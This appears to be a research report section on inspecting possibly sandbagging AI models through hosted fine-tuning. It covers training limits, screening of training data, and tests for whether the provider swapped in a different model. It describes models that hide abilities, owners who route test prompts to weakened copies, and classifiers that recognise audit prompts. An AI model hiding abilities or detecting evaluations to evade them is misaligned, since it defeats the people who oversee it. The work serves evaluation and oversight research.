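Suppose an inspector has 160 demonstrations of a hidden ability, and the service allows five epochs with a batch size of 8. The run then has 160 × 5 / 8 = 100 updates. In a simplified picture of training, each update closes a fixed fraction k of the remaining distance between the locked model and an unlocked one. After T updates, the model has covered this share of the distance:

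progress = 1 − (1 − k)ᵀ

Suppose that at a good learning rate, each update covers a fraction k = 2% of the remaining distance. The model then covers 87% of the original distance in 100 updates. If the service caps the learning rate at a tenth of that, k falls to 0.2% and the model covers only 18% in 100 updates.

The ability may not return in proportion to the amount of training. When Le and colleagues edited one locked model's internal values, accuracy stayed low until they had moved about 61% of the way to the unlocked state. If training works similarly, the run at the good learning rate passes this point after 47 updates, while the capped run would need 471. The capped run would then end with a score close to where it started, so the inspector would see no partial recovery to suggest training for longer. If the cap reduces d from 0.95 to 0.2, a failed run favors the ability being absent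 by only 1.25 to 1, down from 20 to 1, even when s, the chance that the owner spoils the run, is zero.

An inspector can often get around a limit on epochs. Putting five copies of each demonstration in the file would turn the 100 updates into 500, just enough in this example. A batch size of 1 would give 800 updates, although each would be noisier. Some services also let customers continue training from an already tuned model. These workarounds fail if the owner removes duplicates or limits the total amount of training.

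Duplicating examples also helps with very small datasets. In the auditing game, the blue team trained on one demonstration for up to 64 epochs. OpenAI allows at most 50 epochs, and Microsoft rejects files with fewer than ten examples. Training for seven epochs on a file with ten copies of the demonstration would stay within both limits and show it to the model 70 times.

To test whether a cap on the learning rate matters, the inspector can set the multiplier to the highest value the service allows. If that setting makes the loss jump or spoils the model's ordinary answers, the best rate is probably below the cap. If it barely changes the model, the inspector should not treat a failed run as evidence that the ability is missing.

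Less visible limits can also reduce how much a model learns. Amazon's warm-up setting raises the learning rate gradually at the start of a run. If the rate rises in a straight line over all 100 updates, its average is half the value the inspector chose. Microsoft's service pauses a reinforcement learning job once it has cost $5,000, so an inspector who tests the model without resuming the job may be testing a partly trained model. OpenAI cuts training examples for its GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models at 65,536 tokens, removing text from the end. A long record of an AI agent breaking into a computer system could lose the final steps, in which the attack succeeds.

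### Loss functions and graders

Customers of the commercial services can't write their own supervised loss function. OpenAI and Microsoft let them exclude individual replies in a conversation from the loss, but don't let them add a penalty for damaging the model's other behavior. An inspector who needs strong training may therefore have to accept some damage to the model.

In reinforcement learning, the inspector's grader has much of the influence of a loss function. It can give partial credit, such as for finding a software flaw without exploiting it. But OpenAI warns that its method can't improve a model with a 0% success rate. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has only a 0.8% chance of any success in eight tries at a prompt, and a 6% chance in 64. OpenAI's compute multiplier probably helps by allowing more exploration, but the inspector doesn't control how the attempts are made.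 With Tinker, an inspector could write a loop that feeds in successful attempts from another model.

Supervised training before reinforcement learning would also help, and this combination worked well in the earlier experiments on sandbagging models. OpenAI's models did not allow it, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o supported only supervised and preference training, while o4-mini supported only reinforcement learning. If a model like o4-mini had avoided every rewarded strategy, the run would have failed, and the inspector could not have shown the model good examples first. Google allows the two steps in sequence, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*.

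Limits on the grader can cause successes to be scored as failures. Microsoft runs customers' grading programs on one processor core, with 2 gigabytes of memory, no network connection and a time limit of two minutes. This is enough to check a mathematical answer but would be too little to check many cyberattacks, which need a realistic target system to run against. If the program times out on a successful attempt and returns a zero, training discourages the behavior the inspector was looking for. Microsoft also has a private preview of graders that run on the customer's own servers, which would avoid most of these limits.

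### Layers and adapter size

A service that adapts only the attention layers would perform worse than one that also adapts the MLP layers, but the inspector could not use the settings usually offered to find out which layers are adapted. The job would appear to run normally and give a disappointing result.

Adapter size matters less in a search for hidden abilities, since even a rank-1 adapter has room for a thousand demonstrations. It becomes important if the inspector wants to know what the owner could teach the model with hundreds of millions of tokens. As a rough rule for supervised training, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* recommends at least as many adapter parameters as there are tokens in the training answers.

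### Checkpoints and loss curves

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. The best one is often not the last, because a model can learn a skill and then overfit, memorizing the training examples and doing worse on new questions. Microsoft saves a checkpoint after every epoch but offers only the three most recent when a job finishes. Dennis and colleagues' travel-booking model was at its best after three of 20 epochs. In a run like that, Microsoft would offer only the checkpoints from epochs 18, 19 and 20. The inspector could recover something close to the epoch 3 checkpoint by running a separate three-epoch job, if the budget allows.

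OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning keeps the three checkpoints with the highest average reward on a validation set, which the inspector uploads with the training data. This is better than keeping the latest three if the grader rewards the target ability itself. But if the grader gives partial credit for easier steps, the service may discard the checkpoint that was best at the full task. Uploading the validation set also lets the owner see some of the inspector's questions in advance, so the inspector should keep the final test questions out of it.

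Loss curves help an inspector work out why a run failed, which a low score alone doesn't show. In the simplified example above, if the loss is proportional to the square of the remaining distance, it falls by 98% at the good learning rate but by only a third at the capped one. A curve that is still falling steadily at the end suggests that the run was too short. If the training loss falls but the validation loss rises, the model is probably memorizing. If both level off at low values and the target ability is still missing, the failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability, though the model may have learned the wording of good answers without the skill behind them.

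Microsoft reports the training loss at every update and the validation loss after every epoch. With a batch size of 1, the first epoch's training losses are close to what an inspector needs to calculate excess description length, and so to judge whether a successful run revealed an ability the model already had or taught it a new one.

### Calibration on an open model

Published results from commercial fine-tuning services are a poor guide to d. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested how well OpenAI's and Google's services could teach their models new facts. The tuned models averaged 37% accuracy on questions that required them to apply new information and 19% when training had to update something they already knew. OpenAI's models did better than Google's, but customers could not separate the model's effect from the service's. The study tested whether fine-tuning could teach new facts,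 not whether it could reveal abilities the models already had, and newer models have since replaced those it used, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5.

An inspector can get a more relevant figure by calibrating the method on an open model, using the locked-copy test described earlier. The second team, which tries to recover the hidden abilities, must work within the limits of the owner's API, including those on epochs, adapter size, saved checkpoints and number of jobs. The share of abilities the team recovers estimates d for that limited method. Copies that never had the ability should go through the same training, to show how often the training produces a false success.

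Suppose the second team recovers the ability in 28 of 40 copies. The estimate of d is 0.7, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.55 to 0.82. If s is 0.1, a failed run on the owner's model favors absence of the ability by a ratio of about 2.7, with a range of 2.0 to 3.8 across the interval. With unrestricted settings and a d of 0.95, the ratio would be 6.9.

The second team can also lift one restriction at a time. If allowing 50 epochs instead of five raises the recovery rate from 70% to 90%, while larger adapters make no difference, the inspector knows to negotiate with the owner for more epochs.

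The estimate carries over only if the training is the same. A multiplier of 1 on the owner's service might correspond to a much higher or lower learning rate than the one in the calibration. An inspector could partly check this using a service that hosts open models. For example, they could train gpt-oss-20b through Microsoft's service, repeat the job on their own machines at several learning rates and see which loss curve matches. That would show roughly what rate the service uses for the open model, though the owner may use different defaults for its closed ones.

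The two models must also respond similarly to training. A small open model may be easier to unlock than a much larger one with a different design and far more reinforcement learning. The hidden abilities should be about as difficult as the target ability, and the demonstrations should be about as good as those in the real run. If only human experts can supply demonstrations for the real run, the calibration should not use a stronger model's answers. The locks also need to resemble whatever the owner might have used.

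If a service allows further training of a tuned model, as Microsoft's does for OpenAI models, the inspector can calibrate on the inspected model itself. The inspector first trains the model to hide an ability it openly has, then runs a second job to try to restore it. This test uses the owner's real settings and the inspected model, so it removes the biggest doubts about learning rates and model size. However, like any trial run on a harmless skill, it gives no information about s.

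## Screening of the inspector's training data

Companies that sell fine-tuning check customers' data and the resulting models for signs of misuse, with good reason. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, describes an experiment in which ten training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. But an inspector looking for a dangerous ability needs training data much like an attacker's. Screening can block or weaken the inspector's run, and it lets the owner see what the inspector suspects.

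### Where the owner can screen

Screening can start with the uploaded file. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, describes an automatic check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the check finds content above a set severity, the job fails and Microsoft names the kinds of harm involved. Customers can't change the thresholds.

OpenAI also rejects whole files. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer posted an error message that blames "too many examples" that violate the company's usage policies, or an attempt to produce outputs that would, but gives no threshold. The customer had checked the file with OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged nothing, and reported that OpenAI accepted the same file for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o models. Another customer describes a similar mismatch in *Public Moderation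 API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*. An inspector therefore can't use the public tool, or a trial on an older model, to predict whether a file will pass.

The owner could also intervene during training. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) lists earlier defenses that add safety examples, remove problematic data or steer the model's activations away from unwanted concepts. The job finishes normally, but the model learns something different from what the inspector's file would have taught it.

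The owner can test the model after training. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company assesses each model in 13 categories, including violence, propaganda and "illicit" content, which covers instructions for illegal acts. If too many examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it was. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and withholds it if too many answers are harmful. In *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a customer's log shows that training finished, but an internal error in the safety check then stopped the job. The check's name suggests that it measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests. If an inspector had removed the refusals on purpose, the model would probably fail the check.

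Finally, the owner can filter the model's answers when the inspector queries it. Microsoft lets some approved customers loosen these filters, but its checks on training are separate. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes an organization whose training job failed despite this approval, because the check classified some of its data as violent. The organization needed those examples to build a classifier.

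### Why inspection data look like misuse

A filter screens the content of a file, so it can't distinguish a government tester from a criminal if both upload the same worked example of a cyberattack. Switching to milder material would weaken the inspector's evidence, because the best evidence comes from training the model on the suspected ability itself.

The conflict depends partly on what the owner checks for. Microsoft's four kinds of harm don't include computer crime or biological weapons, so some inspection data might pass, but OpenAI's "illicit" category is broader. The check on the finished model causes a further problem. If the inspector succeeds in getting the model to produce working attack plans, the owner is more likely to block it, because the owner wants to keep such models out of use.

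### How often screening catches misuse

Neither OpenAI's nor Microsoft's guide gives an error rate for its checks. Egler and colleagues tested a more thorough method. They used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, as an auditing agent that could read the training data, query the model before and after training, and run safety tests before giving the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested the agent on 13 models trained through OpenAI's service, eight with known attacks and five with harmless data, and audited each model 20 times with each set of tools.

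The table gives the percentage of attack audits in which the agent raised the alarm, at three false-alarm rates on the harmless models.

| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the models only | 0 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Training data only | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Training data and queries | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| All tools | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |
| Training data and queries, with a second agent reviewing ten audits | 49.4 | 50.7 | 55.8 |

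The main result, 56.2% detection with 1% false alarms, depends on very few harmless cases. Only 100 audits were of harmless models, covering just five datasets, so the 1% is a single false alarm. Ruling it out would cut detection to 6.2%. Detection would fall much less in the version with a reviewing agent.

The harmless data that the agent misjudged came from fields that matter to inspectors. The agent gave high risk scores to a model trained on proteins' involvement in disease because it mistook the data for false medical information. Egler and colleagues note that deliberately flawed code written for teaching could also look like a source of exploits. Ordinary filters also make mistakes. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer, a public dataset for training helpful assistants, including a passage on the question of what death is.

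An inspector's data would probably be refused more often than the 1% rate for harmless data, because it would resemble the attacks. The agent's instructions assign a risk score of 7 or 8 to responses that "could enable harmful outcomes", a description that would fit the responses in a successful test for a dangerous ability. Openly dangerous demonstrations might also be flagged more than 56% of the time, since the researchers chose attacks that ordinary filters miss.

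Because misuse is rare, most of the owner's alarms would be false. If 100 of every 100,000 fine-tuning jobs were malicious, the agent would catch 56 of them at the rates above and also flag 999 harmless jobs, so about 95% of its alarms would be false. An audit using only the training data and queries cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the training, so the owner could afford to audit every job and have staff review the alarms. Screening reduces the owner's risk, but determined attackers can still get past it.

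### When the owner refuses the job

If the owner rejects the training file before training, the inspector should record the ability as untested, not as a failed run, because the rejection doesn't show how the model would have responded. If the owner applies the filter honestly and it depends only on the data, it would reject the same file whether or not the model had the ability, so the likelihood ratio of the rejection is 1.

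A block after training may provide a little evidence that the model has the ability, because the owner has tested the trained model. If the check blocks 60% of models that have the ability and 40% of those that lack it, a block multiplies the odds that the model has it by 1.5. The evidence is weak because these checks mostly measure whether a model will give harmful answers, not whether the answers would work. The inspector also can't query the blocked model to test whether they would.

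An owner could use screening as an excuse to avoid a revealing test, and the excuse is harder to detect when the ordinary filter is strict. Suppose an honest filter would reject 40% of files like the inspector's, and an owner whose model has the ability being tested for also refuses half of the rest. The chance of a refusal is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 if the model has the ability and 0.4 if it doesn't, so a refusal is only 1.75 times as likely when the ability is present. If the honest filter rejected just 5% of such files, a refusal would be 10.5 times as likely when the ability is present.

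Some refusals are mistakes. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that the same dataset, settings and random seed produced a model that passed OpenAI's checks and later one that failed them. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem. An inspector should ask the reason for a refusal and resubmit the job before suspecting the owner.

### When the owner drops some examples

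With image data, the owner may remove individual examples and train on the rest. OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning* explains that the company excludes images containing people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs. Microsoft also excludes images of people, faces and CAPTCHAs. An inspector testing whether a model could solve CAPTCHAs or track people in surveillance footage would lose the examples the test needed.

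OpenAI tells customers about these removals. *We've added support for vision fine-tuning* quotes a notice that 13 examples contained faces or people and "will not be used for training". In *Issue with Too Many Image Skipping During Vision-Fine-Tuning*, a customer lost 1,730 of 9,443 examples (18%) and was almost certain that most were photographs of plants. The stated reasons included broken links and invalid formats, so the 18% is not a false-alarm rate.

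An owner could remove text examples in the same way without telling the inspector. The job would finish and the loss would fall, but the model would have trained mainly on the least relevant data. The number of updates offers a partial check. An inspector who knows the batch size can use it to estimate how many examples the service used, if the owner reports the number honestly. For example, the log from the earlier failed job shows checkpoints after 873 and 1,746 updates, which is consistent with two passes of 873 batches each.

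The harm from filtering depends on which demonstrations remain. If one is enough to bring out the ability, a filter that misses a few may do little harm. If a filter had a 90% chance of removing each of 20 demonstrations independently, at least one would remain 88% of the time. But a filter that recognizes a topic tends to remove all of the relevant examples or none of them.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the owner removed all the relevant examples from the inspector's file. If training on the full file would reveal the ability 95% of the time and training on the remainder only 10%, then d, the chance that a run reveals an ability the model has, averages 0.525. If s, the chance that a run shows the ability in a model that lacked it, is 0.1, a failed run favors absence by 1.9 to 1. An inspector who assumed that the model had trained on the full file would calculate 18 to 1.

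### When the inspector uses harmless stand-ins

An inspector who expects a refusal may train the model on something harmless, such as ordinary programming rather than cyberattacks. This can leave a hidden ability undetected. In the auditing game, training Oak on reasoning and programming did not restore its hidden hacking ability. Suppose such harmless training reveals 15% of hidden abilities, because some models underperform as broadly as Cedar did. With s at 0.1, a failure to reveal the ability favors absence by only 1.16 to 1, so an inspector who started at even odds would end up 54% sure that the ability was absent.

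Stand-ins that more closely resemble the dangerous tasks may work better. Taylor and colleagues report that the red team used artificial prompts imitating hacking exercises to train Oak to sandbag, and that Oak also sandbagged on exercises it had never seen. Training on similar imitations might undo the sandbagging too. In cybersecurity, the inspector can use exercises in a sealed environment, which are a fairly safe substitute for attacks on real systems. It is harder to find an equally close and harmless substitute for work on biological weapons.

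The inspector can check whether the stand-in data is similar enough to the data it replaces by running the locked-copy test with the stand-in data alone. If the second team recovers the hidden ability in only 3 of 20 copies, a failed run with the same data on the owner's model is very weak evidence that the model has no hidden ability.

A success does not need to be discounted in this way, because a model that solves the real test after training only on harmless tasks has shown that it can. Such training is also less likely to have taught it the answers.

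### What the owner learns from the upload

Even if a run passes every check, its training file shows the owner which ability the inspector suspects, how much the inspector knows about it and what a good answer looks like. An owner that is hiding the ability can then recognize the threat before training begins and tamper with the run, so the upload itself can raise s.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the wider conflict using sets of information. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_M what it needs to know about the evaluation. P_E and R_E are the same for the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when both overlaps contain something:

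P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

In hosted fine-tuning, the inspector needs to train and study a model whose details the owner wants to protect. The owner needs assurance that the inspector is staying within agreed limits, and can get it most easily by reading the inspector's files. Bucknall and colleagues argue that proposals for outside testing have focused on the owner's privacy and mostly neglected the evaluator's.

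The risk has been compared to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the cars recognized official tests from clues such as steering position, speed and air pressure, and changed how the emission controls worked. An AI company would not need to detect tests from such clues, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

Hosted access exposes the final test as well as the training data. For this reason, the organizers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept another set in reserve. Some companies offer not to retain customers' data. Microsoft states that its safety evaluations don't store the training data, only the verdict on the model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an evaluator may be unable to verify such a promise.

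An inspector can choose to use each test question only once. With 300 questions, for example, it could use 100 in each of three inspections. This would make the scores less precise. For a score near 50%, the margin of error would be about 10 points with 100 questions, compared with 6 with all 300. Adding training data on unrelated abilities would make the inspector's main suspicion less obvious, but it wouldn't prevent tampering, because an owner knows what it is hiding and only has to notice some related data.

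Openness with the owner also has advantages. After an early outside test of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but suggest that owners could share more information about the model instead. This suits an inspector who doesn't trust the owner, although the inspector may spend time rediscovering what the owner's staff already know.

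### Exemptions for vetted inspectors

The most direct remedy is to give approved inspectors the unfiltered fine-tuning that Charnock and colleagues include in grey-box access. Companies already make exceptions for selected customers. Microsoft, for example, put fine-tuning of GPT-5 on restricted release in May 2026. OpenAI advises users of a cybersecurity model it is retiring to move to "the most capable cyber model available to you", which suggests that access varies between customers. Neither case shows that the company would switch off screening for a foreign government.

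Owners have serious objections. Training data could leak, and an inspector could use a model trained for cyberattacks to carry one out. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who work with several companies might carry technical knowledge from one to another. They recommend nondisclosure agreements, but a company would struggle to enforce one against a foreign state.

Hosted fine-tuning lets the owner limit these risks. The trained model stays on the owner's servers, so the owner can restrict it to agreed tests, close the inspector's account on a fixed date and delete the model afterward. An owner that gave the inspector the weights could do none of this. The owner can also keep an exemption narrow, for example by allowing demonstrations of cyberattacks but not of biological weapons.

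The owner can also give the inspector a version of the model without refusal training, called a helpful-only model. The inspector then doesn't have to train refusals away, and can more easily tell whether a model is refusing to answer or lacks the ability. But this version may still sandbag. Removing refusals did not restore the hidden abilities in the auditing game, so the inspector would still need demonstrations of the target ability and permission to upload them.

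A logged exemption would turn off the block but record what the inspector did, so the owner could investigate later if someone misused the model. Charnock and colleagues list such audit trails among the safeguards for outside access. The owner could also give the inspector a signed receipt with the number of examples accepted and a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. The receipt would rule out an innocent explanation for missing examples, though it would not prove that the owner trained on the file.

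A full log makes the privacy problem worse, because it preserves the inspector's data for the owner to study. A neutral third party could keep the file and open it only in a dispute, while the owner keeps the hash. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a broader role for such an intermediary, which would see the whole evaluation and pass each side only what it needs. They expect owners to resist giving up that much control. Rival governments might also struggle to find a third party they both trust.

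### Keeping the data hidden from the owner

Ordinary encryption protects a file in transit or on disk, but the computer has to decrypt it for training. The file would stay hidden during training in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The inspector could send encrypted data to the enclave, and the owner could supply the weights, without either seeing the other's material.

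Enclaves are not yet an established solution for fine-tuning. The demonstration that Bucknall and colleagues describe ran only a benchmark, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues note that all parties had to be online at the same time, and that such privacy tools need to become more efficient at large computations. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, treat enclaves as one layer of protection alongside physical and legal safeguards. They prefer on-site evaluation but do not consider it currently feasible.

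Hiding the data would also stop the owner from screening it in the usual way. To give the owner some assurance, the two sides could agree on a screening program that runs inside the enclave and reports only whether the file passed. However, the program would have to allow the dangerous material that the inspection requires, so the two sides would still need to agree in advance on which abilities the inspector may test.

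## Whether the model trained is the model under inspection

With hosted fine-tuning, the inspector names a model and uploads data but can't see which model the owner's service trains. Substitution means training or serving a different model from the one under inspection. This is one way an owner can spoil a run, so it raises s and lowers the ceiling of 1/s on what a failed run can show. Many tests try to identify a model from its answers, but nearly all need trusted outputs from the claimed model for comparison, and an inspector of a rival's unreleased model may have none.

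### Kinds of substitute

An owner who wants a model to look weak can substitute a different one. A smaller sibling has fewer parameters and is weaker at almost everything. An earlier checkpoint may lack only what the model learned late in training. A compressed copy stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run and only slightly less capable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that an 8-bit copy of Llama-3-70B scored 77.8% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared with 78.2% for the original. The owner can also train a copy to lose only the ability the owner wants to hide.

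The compressed copy is hard to detect but would rarely change the result of an inspection. A smaller model from the same family would change the result, but it is easier to detect because its answers differ more from the original's. The copy with one missing ability is the most worrying, since it could reverse the inspector's conclusion while answering ordinary prompts normally.

Most research on substitution concerns resellers who charge for an expensive model and serve a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial services of this kind and found that one selling access to GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers measurably different from those of the official versions. A reseller has to divert a lot of traffic to save much money, whereas an owner under inspection needs to fool only the inspector and knows which account the inspector uses.

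*One Token Is Enough* (2026) considers providers that recognize known test prompts and answer them with the genuine model. An owner could instead answer ordinary prompts with the genuine model and send only prompts about the target ability to a weaker copy.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Cai and colleagues state the problem as a statistical hypothesis. Let P_spec(y | x) be the probability that the claimed model gives answer y to prompt x, and let P_actual(y | x) be the same probability for the model behind the API. If the provider is honest, the null hypothesis is true:

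H₀: P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every prompt x

The tester can't observe these probabilities directly, but can compare samples of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024) introduced this approach, and Cai and colleagues adopted its statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a similarity score k, which counts the positions at which two answers to a prompt have the same token:

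MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are answers from the claimed model, b and b′ are answers from the API, and E is an average over many pairs. If the same model produced all the answers, pairs from different sources are as similar as pairs from one source, and the terms cancel.

Suppose two answers from the claimed model match at 12 positions on average, two answers from the API match at 14, and an answer from the claimed model matches one from the API at 9. MMD² is then 12 + 14 − 18 = 8. To find out whether 8 is more than chance would produce, the tester mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recomputes MMD², perhaps 1,000 times. If 20 of the 1,000 splits give 8 or more, the p-value is 0.02. At the usual 5% threshold, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

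Cai and colleagues found that compressed copies of a model are hard to detect from text. They trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of a model, and the classifiers identified the right version 49% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had used the same setup to reach about 98% accuracy on different models and about 80% on models of different sizes from one series.

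The MMD test did little better. Its power, the chance of detecting a real substitution, stayed below 0.2 for smaller models even when the compressed copy answered every query. It worked better on larger models, but when the copy answered only 20% of the queries, the power fell to about 0.05, which is the false-alarm rate of a test with a 5% threshold.

Token probabilities were a stronger signal. The same weights should give the same probabilities for the same text, apart from small differences between machines and software, so comparing them can reveal even that a model has been compressed. But as of March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens, and Anthropic returned none. A provider can also stop returning probabilities, or return genuine ones only for queries it recognizes as tests. The tester also needs the claimed model's weights to calculate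 what the probabilities should be.

### Newer tests and what they need

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that takes one answer from the API for each prompt and 100 from a genuine copy of the model on the tester's own machine. The test scores all 101 answers by how highly the genuine copy ranks their tokens, then records where the API's answer falls among them. If the two models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere, so answers that cluster at one end across prompts indicate a difference. The test often detected 4-bit copies, but it missed nearly all 8-bit copies of two of the three models.

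Honest providers also change a model's answers by adjusting the sampling temperature (how random its choice of tokens is) or adding a system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for this by finding the temperature at which the whole batch of answers looks most typical of the claimed model. It then counts the individual answers that remain too surprising. When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. The rank-based and MMD tests never detected substitution at this rate when the researchers calibrated them for the same range of honest settings.

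One of the misses matters for inspections because the substitute was an earlier release of the same size, which is close to an earlier checkpoint. When Qwen3.6-27B, served from its developer's own platform, replaced Qwen3.8-27B, the method never detected 10% substitution in longer answers and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. It detected the same older model from another provider 69% of the time at the 10% rate, so the way a provider runs a model can help to disguise it. An owner that diverted only the relevant prompts to a weaker copy would be even harder to catch. If five of 200 test prompts concern hacking, the weaker copy needs to answer only those five, or 2.5% of the total.

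In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a test for coding agents that lists every configuration a provider is allowed to use and rejects the provider's claim only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. This matters because, in their results, the rank-based and MMD tests wrongly flagged every honest service that had switched off the model's reasoning. The new method reached an average AUC of 0.992, meaning that a random substitute scored as more suspicious than a random honest service about 99% of the time. It also perfectly separated honest services from models altered by further training, including one that had lost its refusals, so it might catch a copy with a missing ability. Its AUC was lower, at 0.877, for substitutes whose weights blended the claimed model's with a related model's.

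Some tests don't need the weights. *KBF* (2026) describes a method of asking factual questions near the edge of a model's knowledge, where different models make different mistakes. The method caught all 155 substitutions in the main experiment and raised no false alarms in 16 controls, but the answer pattern it compares against comes from an official API.

Fingerprints are used to test whether one model descends from another. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a method that checks whether a suspect model agrees with its supposed parent more often than with unrelated models. On more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters, 90% to 95% of the links it reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real links. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) used multiple-choice questions to which the parent gives unusual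 wrong answers, and detected 87.8% of related models with 1% false alarms. Both teams assumed that nobody had altered the suspect model to evade the test.

Another approach hides a signal in the reasoning summary, the short account of its thinking that some models show with an answer. In Zhang, Sun and colleagues' *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), a trusted auditor trains a small adapter for each model so that its summaries favor a secret set of words, and later checks summaries for those words. On models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, this method, called SUMMARK, caught at least 97.5% of substitutions on average in each of three subjects, with a false alarm rate of 1%. It needs the provider's cooperation, and it checks only the summary, so an owner could write the summary with the genuine model and the answer with another.

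| Method | What it examines | What it needs from the claimed model |
|---|---|---|
| *Model Equality Testing* | Overall similarity of answers | A trusted source of answers |
| Zhu and colleagues | Rank of each answer | The weights |
| *API-TAIL* | Answers that remain surprising | The weights |
| Lu and colleagues | Coding sessions and separate test questions | The weights or the developer's own service |
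| *KBF* | Factual recall | The official API |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Agreement on the next token | Answers from the supposed parent |
| Zhang and colleagues (Stemma) | Multiple-choice answers | Token scores from the supposed parent |
| Zhang and colleagues (SUMMARK) | Reasoning summaries | Access before deployment and the provider's cooperation |

### When there is no trusted reference

These requirements make sense when the suspect is a reseller or a company that has copied someone else's model, because the model's developer then supplies the reference or runs the test itself. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) assumes full access to the base model because the model's owner is usually the one looking for copies. In an inspection, the developer is the suspect, so its official API can't serve as the trusted reference if inspectors are checking whether that API runs the model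 the developer says it does.

If the owner has published the weights, the inspector can use any of these tests, but can also download the model and train it without the owner's service. If the model is unreleased, the inspector may have only the owner's answers. Repeated tests could then show that the service gave similar answers in March and April, but not that the model was the right one in March.

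If the owner also sells the model to ordinary customers, the inspector can partly check for a substitution by buying access through accounts with no visible link to the inspection and comparing the answers with those from the inspection service. To pass, the owner would have to give customers and the inspector the same model, and it would lose customers if that model were weakened. The inspector should buy directly from the owner, since a reseller might have substituted a different model.

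The owner may still recognize the test prompts. Lu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on ten leaked audits. It identified at least 99.6% of later audits that used artificial coding tasks, but at most 1.1% of audits that used real problems from the same software projects as other customers' requests. An inspector can therefore make the comparison harder to spot by using prompts that resemble customers' real work.

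A match shows only that the inspector received what customers receive. The owner may have weakened the public version too, perhaps as a safety measure, and may keep a stronger one for its own use. A mismatch doesn't prove cheating, because the two services may use different settings.

### A switch after the identity test

Even a perfect reference may not help if the owner waits until training to switch models. Suppose the inspector tests the original model against the reference and it passes. The inspector then uploads 500 demonstrations of hacking, but the owner's service trains a copy that lacks the hacking ability and returns the result under the expected name. The trained model does badly on the hacking exercises, and the inspector wants to know whether it came from the model that passed the test.

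An equality test would show that the trained model differs from the original, but honest training also changes a model's answers. Zhu and colleagues could detect LoRA fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data. The inspector would need to compare the trained model with the claimed model after the same training, and could produce that second model only with the weights.

A fingerprint should survive fine-tuning, so an honestly trained model would pass. But the weakened copy would probably pass too, because it descends from the same model.

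The effect on the evidence depends on when dishonest owners make the switch. Suppose that s is 0.1 and d is 0.95, and that half of the 0.1 comes from owners who serve a weakened copy from the start and half from owners who switch only for training. An identity test that catches 90% of the early switches and never accuses an honest owner leaves 0.005 of the first half and all 0.05 of the second. The chance that a model with the ability passes the identity test and then fails the run is:

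0.005 + 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1

Together, the two results favor absence by 10 to 1, compared with 6.9 to 1 without the identity test. If every dishonest owner waits until training, the test leaves the ratio at 6.9 to 1.

The inspector could try to catch the later switch by running a fine-tuning job with a tiny learning-rate multiplier, which OpenAI's service allows. The job should barely change the model, so if the returned model doesn't match the original, the service may have trained another copy. But as with other trial runs, the owner can run this job honestly and still make the switch in others.

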